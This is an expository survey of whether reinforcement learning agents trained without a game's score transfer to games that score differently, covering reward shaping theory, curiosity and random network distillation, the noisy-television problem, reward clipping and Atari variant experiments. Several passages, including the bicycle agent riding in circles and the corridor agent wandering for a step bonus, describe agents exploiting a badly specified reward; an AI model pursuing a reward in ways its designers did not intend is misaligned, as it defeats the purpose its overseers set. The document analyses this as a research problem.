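# Whether agents trained without a score can be transferred between games that score differently

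## Scores, rewards and what it means to transfer an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. Researchers have long used video games to test these programs, partly because games already keep a score. Game-playing programs are therefore usually trained with points as the reward.

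The drawback is that a program trained to collect one game's points learns about both the game and its points, and the two are mixed together in the same neural network. If the points change, it is hard to predict how much of that learning will still be useful. Some researchers instead leave out the score and train the program on other signals, such as its own curiosity. Experiments are needed to tell whether programs trained this way transfer better to games whose points are different, missing or hidden from the player. Understanding those experiments requires some vocabulary.

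### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* $s$, which in a game means the position of everything on the screen plus anything hidden, such as a timer. The agent picks an *action* $a$, and the environment changes to a new state $s'$. The *dynamics* are the rule for that change, written as a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ because many games involve chance. A separate rule, the *reward function* $R(s, a, s')$, assigns a number to the change.

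In the standard setup for Atari games, the agent receives the pixels of the screen as input and the change in score as its reward. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) also uses this setup. A reward that comes from the environment, such as the change in score, is *extrinsic*. An *intrinsic* reward is one that the agent computes for itself, for example from how badly it predicted the next frame, which is one form of curiosity.

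A game's dynamics are separate from its reward function. In Breakout, the ball bounces off a brick and the brick vanishes, whether the brick is worth one point or seven.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, $\pi$. To compare policies one needs a way to add up rewards over time, and the usual way is to shrink later rewards by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the reward for the very next action counts in full and a reward $t$ steps after that one counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The *value function* gives the expected discounted total from a state onwards:

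$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Many agents learn an estimate of this function and use it to choose actions. Some also learn a *world model*, which predicts the dynamics, and plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them in the game.

A world model of the dynamics does not include the score, whereas a value function depends on the dynamics, the policy and the reward. As Rusu and colleagues point out, changing the reward in a few states can therefore shift the values everywhere, because it affects every state from which the agent might later reach them.

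### Five cells and one point

A small game shows how much the usefulness of an agent's learning can vary when only the points change. The game is a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Cells 1 and 5 are *terminal*, meaning that entering them ends the game. Here $\gamma = 0.9$, and the agent gets one point for entering cell 1 and nothing for anything else.

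The best policy is to go left from everywhere. Cell 2 is worth 1, because the next action earns the point, with no discount. The start is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, because the point comes on the second step, and cell 4 is worth 0.81.

If the left end gives 100 points instead of 1, every value grows a hundredfold, with the start rising to 90, but the best policy doesn't change. If the single point moves to the right end instead, the best policy reverses in every cell. An agent that kept its old policy would walk left and score 0, although the start is again worth 0.9 under the best policy. It would do worse than an agent that had learned nothing and chose its direction by coin flip at each step, which would reach the right end half the time and give the start a value of about 0.38.

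Adding a small bonus looks more innocent than moving the prize. Keep the point at the left end and add 0.2 to every step, including the last one, as a designer might do to reward survival. Finishing by the shortest route now earns

$$0.2 + 0.9 \times (1 + 0.2) = 1.28$$

while stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever earns

$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.9^2 \times 0.2 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.9} = 2.0$$

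So the best policy is to wander and never finish. This holds for any bonus above 1/9 of a point per step (about 0.11). With a smaller bonus, the agent still does best to walk left and collect the prize.

### Reward changes that preserve the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes of reward are safe, in the sense that they leave the best policy alone whatever the dynamics. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is safe, which covers the hundredfold prize. It is also safe to add an extra reward of the form

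$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the *potential*, is a function that assigns a number to each state. Adding extra rewards to guide a learner goes by the name of *shaping*, and this variety is potential-based shaping.

It works because the extra rewards along any route from the same starting state have the same sum. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel, then those in $\Phi(s_2)$, and so on until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's value from $s_0$ changes by this amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

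There is a condition attached for games that end. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build it into their definition: the potential must be zero in terminal states. The 0.2 bonus in the corridor fails exactly here. For a step between two inner cells to pay an extra 0.2, the inner cells need a potential of $-2$, because $0.9 \times (-2) + 2 = 0.2$. But then a step into either end has to pay an extra 2, and the bonus pays only 0.2. With the larger exit payment, finishing on the left would be worth $0.2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.9$ against 2.0 for wandering, and the original gap of 0.9 would be back. (In a game without an end, a constant bonus on every step is harmless, since every policy collects it forever.)

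Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change of reward may produce worse policies unless one assumes something about the dynamics. In the corridor, for example, a bonus of 0.05 per step does no harm, even though it fits neither safe form. Skalse and colleagues note that when the dynamics are known, one may also freely change the reward for impossible moves. A prize of 50 for jumping from cell 4 straight to cell 1 makes no difference in a corridor without jumps, but it would make a large difference in a new level that had them.

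Bonuses outside the safe forms have caused trouble in real experiments. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on their early attempt to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on each return towards the goal. A bonus based on a potential would have penalised the agent for riding away. This is an early example of the reward-specification problem, the difficulty of writing a reward that an agent maximises by doing what the designer wants.

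The theorem covers only a narrow range of transfers. It guarantees that an agent can keep its old policy if the new scoring system is the old one rescaled, or differs from it by a potential. Game designers have no particular reason to stay within those limits when they write new rules.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, giving the learner a potential-based bonus has the same effect on its updates as using the potential as its initial value estimate. For those algorithms, loading an old value function into a new game is therefore a form of shaping. It changes where learning starts and how long it takes, but not which policy is best in the new game. An agent that brought the left-end values into a corridor with the prize on the right would start with misleading estimates, but it could still learn to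 go right, provided it kept trying that direction occasionally.

### New points, a new variant, or a new game

Outside toy examples, a change in points often comes with other changes. "A different scoring system" can mean three distinct situations: the same game with new points, a variant or new level of the game, or a different game altogether.

Rusu and colleagues describe several rule sets on the original cartridge of the Atari game Breakout, which illustrate the difference. In the basic game, the player has to clear two walls of bricks and lose as few balls as possible. In "Timed Breakout", the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible, and lost balls do not matter as long as one of the five remains. The ball, paddle and bricks behave identically in both, so almost nothing changes except the points, although the screen displays seconds instead of the score. In "Breakthru", the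 ball passes through the bricks instead of bouncing off them. This changes the dynamics, which makes Breakthru a variant. Space Invaders, with its cannon and descending aliens, is a different game.

How much of an agent could remain valid depends on which of these it faces. The entries below follow from the definitions and show the most that could carry over, though an actual network may retain less.

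| Learned part | Same game, new points | Variant or new level | Different game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual features | Valid | Valid where the graphics stay the same | Only general ones, such as edges and moving objects |
| World model | Valid for the dynamics, wrong about reward | Valid where the rules stay the same | Mostly invalid |
| Policy | Valid only if the best policy is unchanged | Often a reasonable start | Little reason to expect any use |
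| Exploration habit | Valid | Valid if the obstacles are of a similar kind | Perhaps valid, if the habit is general enough |
| Value function | Wrong, apart from a known rescaling or shift | Approximate at best | Invalid |

An exploration habit is a tendency such as trying each button in an unfamiliar place or heading for rooms the agent has not yet entered. It is the only item in the table that could plausibly transfer to a different game, because it need not depend on anything specific on the screen.

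The entry for visual features under new points is probably too favorable to agents trained on the score. Training a network only to predict points doesn't encourage it to represent an object that never affected them, and the new scoring system may award points for that object. Training on curiosity or prediction instead of the score would have encouraged the network to represent the object, which is one of the better arguments for expecting an agent trained without the score to transfer well. However, those signals can also fill a network with detail that is irrelevant to any scoring system.

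A policy is even harder to transfer when the game itself changes, because the same button may do something else. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, illustrate this with a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Suppose the new task keeps the actions "Forward" and "Backward" but turns the car round. Each action now pushes the car the opposite way, and the old policy is useless until someone supplies a mapping between the two tasks or the agent learns one.

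### Measuring transfer

The *source* is the game or reward that the agent trains on first, and the *target* is the one it moves to. The survey *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes transfer, in which the agent moves from one problem to another, from *generalisation*, in which it trains on a set of problems and is then tested on a separate set.

*Zero-shot* performance is what the agent achieves on the target before any learning there. Taylor and Stone call the improvement over an untrained agent at that point the jumpstart. Another option is to let the agent keep learning on the target and measure its *performance after a fixed budget* of training. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) lists this among its measures. Further training that starts from the network weights learned on the source is called *fine-tuning*.

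A fixed-budget result means little without a comparison. Rusu and colleagues fine-tune their agents for 10 million steps on the new variant and compare them with agents trained on it from scratch for the same number of steps. If the transferred agent does worse than the one trained from scratch, the result is *negative transfer*. This happens at zero-shot in the corridor, where the old policy scores 0 and the coin-flipper scores 0.38. After enough games with the new prize, both agents could reach 0.9, so anyone making a claim about transfer needs to state when they measured it.

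It also needs to specify whether training time on the source counts. Taylor and Stone distinguish counting the total time, source included, from counting only the time on the target and ignoring the time already spent on the source. Most of the methods they survey use the second measure, which makes transfer look better. That is reasonable if one long period of training will serve many later games, but harder to defend for a single target that the agent could have learned directly in less time.

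Scores are hard to compare between scoring systems, because 500 points may be a good result under one set of rules and a poor one under another. Taylor and Stone give the example of an agent that accumulates 1,000 units of reward with transfer and 500 without, an improvement of 100 per cent. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves that percentage unchanged, but adding 500 units to each total reduces it to 50 per cent, even though the agents play no differently. Rusu and colleagues adjust for differences of scale by expressing each score as a percentage of what an agent achieves when trained from scratch on that variant for 200 million steps. This percentage can exceed 100, because the reference agents are often far from perfect.

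"Zero-shot" has a second, more specialised meaning. When Rusu and colleagues test an agent zero-shot, they give it no information about how the rules have changed in the new variant. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research programme in which the dynamics stay fixed and the agent receives the new reward function, from which it must immediately produce a good policy without fine-tuning or planning. An agent could do very well on that test and still fail in a game where it isn't told how points are scored.

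### Training without the score

"Reward-free" training does not use the game's score, but the agent still has an objective. Training adjusts its network to increase a curiosity bonus, or to reduce the error in predicting the next frame or which button a human player pressed. Each of these objectives favours some behaviour and some knowledge over others, much as a score does.

Di Ventura and colleagues use "reward-free" more strictly, only for methods whose objective contains no reward signal of any kind. One example is learning which states a policy will tend to visit, the idea behind successor features. They call a method "pseudo reward-free" if it trains on invented, randomly drawn reward functions. Both kinds are reward-free in the wider sense, since neither uses the game's own points.

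An agent could explore the five-cell corridor without any points until it has a perfect world model. If it is then told that the reward is at the right end, it can plan two steps to the right and earn the full 0.9 on its first attempt, whereas an agent trained on the left-end prize would earn 0. If it isn't told where the reward is, the model doesn't help it choose, because the dynamics on the two sides are mirror images, and it has to walk to one end to find out. A wrong guess in the corridor loses only one game, but when the first point in a game takes hundreds of correct actions to reach, finding out what earns points may be most of the work.

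## Curiosity without a score on Atari, Mario and Doom

One way to train an agent without points is to reward it for reaching situations that it cannot yet predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) built such an agent for the shooter Doom and the platform game Super Mario Bros. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained curious agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and in its main experiments used the score only to evaluate the agents. Both papers also moved agents to unfamiliar levels or maps, but the new level or map had its own reward in only one of those experiments.

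### How prediction error becomes a reward

Alongside its policy, a curious agent has networks that predict what its actions will do. Each step of the game goes as follows.

1. An *embedding* network $\phi$ converts the current frame $x_t$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x_t)$, usually much shorter than the list of pixels.
2. The agent chooses an action $a_t$. A second network, the *forward model* $f$, predicts the embedding of the next frame from $\phi(x_t)$ and $a_t$.
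3. The game moves on to frame $x_{t+1}$, and the embedding network converts that frame too.
4. The agent receives the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome as its reward.
5. Training adjusts the forward model to make this error smaller, and adjusts the policy towards actions that make it larger.

Written out, and leaving aside a scaling constant, the reward is

$$r_t = \lVert f(\phi(x_t), a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

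Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and the ball in Breakout is about to hit a brick for the first time. The forward model predicts (0.3, 0.5), the next frame turns out to be (0.3, 0.9), and the agent earns $0.4^2 = 0.16$. After many similar collisions the model predicts (0.3, 0.8), and the same event earns only 0.01. To keep its reward up, the agent has to find something else that the model gets wrong. (The embeddings in the experiments of Burda and colleagues have 512 numbers.)

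Hitting a brick earns the same number of points throughout training, but the curiosity reward for hitting it fades. The agent's value function therefore has to track a changing target, which makes learning less stable. Burda and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the rewards by a running estimate of their spread and collecting experience from 128 copies of the game at once.

### Four ways to describe a frame

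The choice of embedding determines what counts as surprising. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep watching the leaves, even though they don't affect it.

Their solution is to train the embedding on a different task, *inverse dynamics*, in which a network guesses which action the agent took between two consecutive frames. The network can do this without representing the leaves, because they don't help predict the action. The forward model then makes its predictions in terms of the embedding's features, so the leaves no longer affect the reward.

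Burda and colleagues compared inverse-dynamics features with three alternatives: raw pixels, the output of a network with fixed random weights, and the embedding from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a frame so that it can reconstruct it. They judged each by whether it is stable (the same frame keeps the same embedding throughout training), compact, and sufficient (it keeps everything important).

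| Embedding | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result without the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every game compared |
| Random network | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Good, sometimes better than learned features |
| Autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No better than random or inverse-dynamics features, and somewhat unstable |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Perhaps | Good, ahead of random features in 55% of the Atari games |

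The researchers were surprised that random features worked so well. They suggest that Atari graphics are simple enough for an untrained network to preserve the important information, and that the forward model benefits from a fixed target.

Inverse dynamics features may have gaps that matter for transfer. Burda and colleagues warn that they may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect, much as score-trained networks may omit objects that never earned points.

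### Why the agent must not know when the game ends

A learning algorithm normally stops adding up rewards at "game over". Burda and colleagues removed this end-of-episode signal because it leaks information about the score. In Breakout, an agent that receives +1 for every step it stays alive and no information about bricks still reaches a high score, because it has to return the ball to stay alive.

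Curiosity would also have added a bonus for staying alive. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so each extra step alive adds to the total. The small bonus per step in the five-cell corridor had a similar effect, making it best never to finish. If every reward were negative, the agent would instead try to die as soon as possible.

Without the end-of-game signal, the sum of rewards continues through death into the next game. A constant bonus per step then gives the agent nothing extra for surviving, so only differences in novelty can influence it. The agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

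Burda and colleagues note that earlier experiments without extrinsic reward had neglected the effect of the end-of-episode signal, which may affect how to read the 2017 Mario results. Pathak and colleagues report that their agent learned to kill and dodge enemies with no reward for doing so. They attribute this to curiosity, since an agent that dies early sees little of the level. But their agent received no further reward after a fatal fall, so some of its caution could have come from the end of the episode.

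### What curious agents learned to do

In most of the 48 Atari games, the score rose during training although the agents never received it. Burda and colleagues found that agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting player in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Their appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of training. A random player is easy to beat, but in some games the agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score.

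In Breakout, for example, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks more of them out. Losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks unpredictable frames therefore keeps the ball in play and breaks bricks, scoring points as a by-product.

In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues explain that this happens when the score has little to do with exploration or when the agent explores inefficiently.

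Pong falls between these extremes. A player scores when the opponent misses, but a miss also ends the rally. In the ordinary game against the computer, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, because it was maximising the number of bounces. The researchers then let one curious agent control both paddles. The rallies became so long that they reached a limit of the Atari emulator, which began cycling the background through random colours and stopped responding to the controls. The agent had learned to return the ball, a skill any Pong player needs, but not to win. It would already score well under a system that rewarded long rallies.

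On Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' agent crossed a little over 30% of the first level. It never got past a pit further on, which required a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Burda and colleagues trained their agent for about a hundred times as long with a newer learning algorithm. When they also increased the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Evidently, much of the limit seen in 2017 came from the training rather than from curiosity itself.

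### The noisy television

Prediction error can be high because the agent has seen too few similar situations or because the outcome depends on chance. Experience reduces the first source of error, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty, but not the second, which they call *aleatoric* uncertainty. Prediction-error curiosity rewards both alike, so a curious agent would keep watching a television showing static forever.

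Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

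Inverse-dynamics features protect an agent only from noise unrelated to its actions. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the Doom screen with white noise, their agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. The protection fails if the agent can change the noise with a remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise.

This can also happen in games without a television. Researchers often test on Atari with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game whose rooms hide keys and doors, an agent at the edge of a room then cannot predict whether one more step will take it into the next room. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that an agent trained on both the score and forward-model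 curiosity moved back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent without curiosity averaged 2,497.

That paper also proposes a remedy, *random network distillation* (RND), which replaces the prediction task. The predictor receives the frame the agent has just reached and tries to reproduce the output of a fixed network with random weights. The fixed network always gives the same output for a given frame, so in principle the error is high only when the agent has seen few similar frames. When the RND bonus was added to the game score as a reward, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 8,152, above the human average of 4,753.

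Burda and colleagues also trained RND agents there without the score. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and explored more of them when the sum of rewards continued past "game over". One run reached 21 rooms. Agents have to pick up keys and open doors to see new rooms, which also earns points, and in four out of five runs with the best setting the highest score in a single game was 6,700. The agents did not keep scoring at that level, because picking up a key stopped earning them a curiosity reward once they had done it often enough. An agent trained this way may be able to earn points and still not do it, which would make its ordinary score a poor guide to how quickly it could learn to play for points.

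RND does not help when the frames are noise, because every frame of static is new. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) demonstrated this in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while cells in the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. The best possible prediction for a random pattern is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how well each agent's world model had learned the predictable half.

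| Exploration reward | Remaining error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise floor | 1.86 |

The noise floor in the last row comes from Bhaskara and Wang. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much error will remain in each situation however long the world model trains, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that estimate. A cell of static with an error of 7.07 and an estimated floor of 7.07 gives no reward, while a learnable cell whose error could still fall from 5 to 0 gives a reward of 5. The critic can guide exploration early because judging how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it. In the static cells, its estimate came within 5% of the true floor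 after 400 steps.

Subtracting noise is an older idea. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a predicted variance from the error. Another approach trains several forward models and rewards the agent where they disagree, since with enough data they should all predict the same average for static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) instead rewards improvement in the forward model's predictions. One network predicts how large the error would have been before the forward model's latest update, and the agent's reward is that prediction minus the current error. The forward model doesn't get better at predicting static, so watching it earns no reward on average.

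One experiment compared several methods on a simulated car in a valley by counting how many combinations of position and speed each one visited. In a second version, an extra control froze the car and returned random readings. Coverage fell from 91% to 13% with inverse-dynamics curiosity, from 91% to 61% with disagreement between models, and from 77% to 67% with the improvement reward. The improvement reward was the most robust to noise, but without noise it explored less than several of the other methods.

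Hou and colleagues still describe the noisy television as an open problem. They tested their method on Atari games, with random photographs replacing the screen whenever the agent chose to do nothing, and it performed better in four of six comparisons. But the agents also received the score. Bhaskara and Wang had yet to try their method on Atari or Doom. Neither experiment moved an agent to a game that scores differently, so better curiosity has not yet been shown to improve transfer.

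### Do points lie where novelty lies?

Ignoring static helps an agent score only if pursuing what it can learn also leads it to points. Burda and colleagues suggest that this often happens in games, because designers lead players through a sequence of new challenges and award points along the way. If so, curious agents succeed because of how people design games, and there is less reason to expect them to succeed elsewhere.

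In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) measured how closely novelty and score correlate. They recorded seven agents on Breakout, the submarine game Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, for 100 million frames per agent in each game. One agent did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the score. The other four used either inverse-dynamics curiosity or RND, each with and without the score. Five of the seven also played a wood-chopping task in Minecraft, for 12 million frames each.

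The researchers shrank every frame in these recordings to 8 by 8 pixels in four shades of grey, then calculated three quantities. *Input entropy* is high when an agent has seen many different frames and spread its time evenly among them. *Information gain* measures how much one can learn from the recording about which frame follows which. *Empowerment* measures how strongly the agent's actions determine the next frame. The researchers also calculated how much the frames each agent saw overlapped with those human players saw.

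| Quantity | Correlation with human play | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Novelty therefore matches where people go in a game better than it matches what the game awards points for. This supports part of the designers' explanation, since people evidently visit much of what is new, though Matusch and colleagues caution that nobody knows what instructions the human players had. The link between novelty and points varies greatly between games. The correlation of input entropy with score was 0.85 in Breakout, 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge.

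Even those figures are probably too high. The agent that does nothing sees almost nothing new and scores nothing, which pushes any correlation upwards, and the random agent has a similar effect in some games. Without these two agents, the correlations recalculated from the published table are 0.72 for Breakout, −0.51 for Seaquest and −0.23 for Montezuma's Revenge. Five agents per game are far too few to establish a negative relationship, but outside Breakout there is no evidence in these data that trained agents that see more also score more.

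The scores of individual agents also suggest that Breakout, the example that Burda and colleagues explain in most detail, is an unusually favourable case. In Breakout, both agents trained on curiosity alone earned more points per step over their whole training (0.070 and 0.079) than the agent trained on the score alone (0.058). In Seaquest, the curiosity-trained agents earned 0.18 and 0.14, about the same as random play at 0.15, while the score-trained agent earned 0.76.

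Adding a curiosity reward to the score may change which policy is best, because the reward lacks the potential-based form that guarantees the best policy stays the same. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that never fades may also bias the trained policy away from the best one. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) kept the learning algorithm fixed and varied only the bonus. Recent bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or other games that are hard to explore, and they could reduce scores on easier games. Since RND had done very well on Montezuma's Revenge with a different algorithm, the benefit of a bonus seems to depend heavily on the rest of the setup.

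### Moving curious agents to new levels and maps

Pathak and colleagues used curiosity to train a Mario agent on the first level, then moved it to the next two. They compared the average distance it covered on each new level with that of agents trained with curiosity on that level alone. On the first level, the agent covered 711 units.

| Training | Distance in Level 2 | Distance in Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
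| Level 1 only (zero-shot) | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, longer | 456 (3.5 million) | 42 (5 million) |

In Level 2 the old policy was useless at first but adapted well. After the same amount of training on the new level, the transferred agent was ahead of an agent trained from scratch. It also roughly matched an agent with more training than its own two stages combined (466 against 456, each with a standard error of over 30). It was less dependable than the agent trained from scratch, passing the 200 mark in 64% of cases compared with 88%, but it passed the 600 mark more often, in 43% of cases compared with 15%.

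In Level 3 the opposite happened. The old policy went far without further training, and more training made it worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so its curiosity reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly degenerated. Further training on a reward that has run out can destroy a useful skill. An agent with a steady supply of points would not face this risk in the same way.

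Burda and colleagues repeated the test with their larger setup, training on Level 1-1 and continuing on 1-2 or 1-3. Transfer to 1-2 was strong with both random and inverse-dynamics features. Transfer to 1-3 was weaker, and only the inverse-dynamics agent benefited. They attributed this to a change from day to night colours in 1-3, but Pathak and colleagues describe Level 2 as the night level and Level 3 as a day level like the first. Both groups found that continued training helped more on the second level than on the third, so the third level's difficulty may matter more than its colours.

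These experiments don't test a change in scoring, because the target agents also trained on curiosity alone and only the level changed. The results show that some features and habits carry over to a new level of the same game, but not whether these would help an agent that has to start earning points. Burda and colleagues list transfer from environments without a reward to environments with one as future work.

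Pathak and colleagues had already transferred a curiosity-trained agent to a task with a reward, in Doom. The agent first explored one map on curiosity alone. They then moved it to a map with a different layout and wall textures, where it received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. The best route from the start to the vest took about 350 steps. Agents without curiosity never found the vest from that distance, and agents trained from scratch on curiosity and the reward together succeeded fully in 66% of runs. The pre-trained agent learned faster than the agents trained from scratch and reached a higher reward. A version whose curiosity came from predicting pixels failed completely.

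In the Doom experiment, training without a score did help with a reward that appeared only later, on an unfamiliar map. The task suited this training, though, because finding the vest requires walking down corridors and into distant rooms, which the agent had practised. A reward for standing still or guarding one room would have been a harder test. Pathak and colleagues also did not pre-train an agent to collect some other reward on the first map and then send it after the vest, so the result shows that practice on another map helps, but not that curiosity is better practice than a score. Later researchers trained agents first without a score and then with one on Atari games, whose scoring rules vary much more, and others carried exploration policies into new environments.

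## Score-trained Atari agents under changed rules

How well score-trained agents transfer partly determines whether curiosity prepares an agent better than a score does. Researchers have tested such agents on dozens of altered Atari games. Many of the agents never learned the original scoring exactly, because their training algorithm changed the points before they learned from them.

### How one algorithm copes with different points

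DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that DeepMind researchers described in 2015, learned to play a varied set of Atari games with the same training settings for each. This was difficult because games award points on such different scales. A rally in Pong is worth one point, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards mean larger values for the network to predict and larger corrections when a prediction is wrong, so settings that suit one game can ruin learning in another. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues calculate that doubling the values quadruples the corrections to the network's lower layers.

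DQN's solution is *reward clipping*, which counts any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points, and eating four ghosts in a row brings 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The four ghosts together are worth 3,000 points, or 300 pellets, but after clipping they are worth only four pellets. The agent is therefore trained on rewards that make ghosts hardly worth chasing, but researchers judge it by the original score.

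*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that when every reward in a game is larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximise how often it scores instead of how much. That works well in many Atari games, but *Return-based Scaling* (2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve. The best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same under clipping, because clipping neither multiplies all rewards by one constant nor adds a potential-based bonus.

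Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed an alternative, *PopArt*, that keeps the original points. The network makes its predictions on a standardised scale, and PopArt converts them to the game's own scale:

$$\text{value} = \sigma \times \text{network output} + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running estimates of the average and spread of the values the network must learn. When the agent finds a richer source of points, both estimates rise, and PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions don't change. Suppose that $\mu$ is 50, $\sigma$ is 10 and the output for some situation is 2, which means a value of 70. If $\mu$ then rises to 200 and $\sigma$ to 100, the adjusted layer outputs −1.3 for the same situation, and $100 \times (-1.3) + 200$ is still 70. The network handles only numbers of moderate size, but a 1,600-point ghost is still worth 160 pellets. Van Hasselt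 and colleagues report that PopArt could replace clipping on Atari without reducing overall performance. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), most researchers who wanted unclipped rewards were by then squashing large values with a fixed mathematical function instead.

All of these methods help one algorithm learn many games, but they don't transfer an agent from one game to another. DQN starts each game with a new network with random weights, so nothing learned in Pong carries over to Ms. Pac-Man. To test transfer, researchers have to keep the trained network and change the game.

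### Seventy-two variants of three games

Rusu and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind, using the game variants built into the original cartridges: 32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic. They trained specialist agents on every variant for 200 million steps using Rainbow-IQN, an improved descendant of DQN that also clips rewards. They then tested the agents trained on each basic game on its other variants, first without further training and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning.

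In zero-shot tests, the agents kept their full score under some rule changes and lost nearly all of it under others. They scored 33 in basic Freeway, where a car knocks the chicken back one lane, and 33 again when a collision sent it back to the kerb. With slightly denser traffic, however, they scored 0.4, while specialists reached 26. In Space Invaders, widening the player's cannon reduced the score from 2,168 to 106, about 5% of what specialists achieved.

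Changes also combined in ways that their separate effects wouldn't predict. Randomly varying the cars' speed reduced the Freeway score to 18, but adding the same variation to the denser traffic raised the score from 0.4 to 1.7.

In the published tables, the fine-tuned agent outscored an agent trained from scratch for the same 10 million steps in 67 of the 69 variants. In Freeway with slightly denser traffic, the fine-tuned agent scored 24 and the agent trained from scratch scored 6. The other two variants showed small negative transfer, with scores of 0 against 0.7 in a harder Freeway variant and 68 against 75 in a Breakout variant with a narrow paddle and invisible bricks. The comparison does not count the 200 million steps for which the fine-tuned agents had already trained on the basic game.

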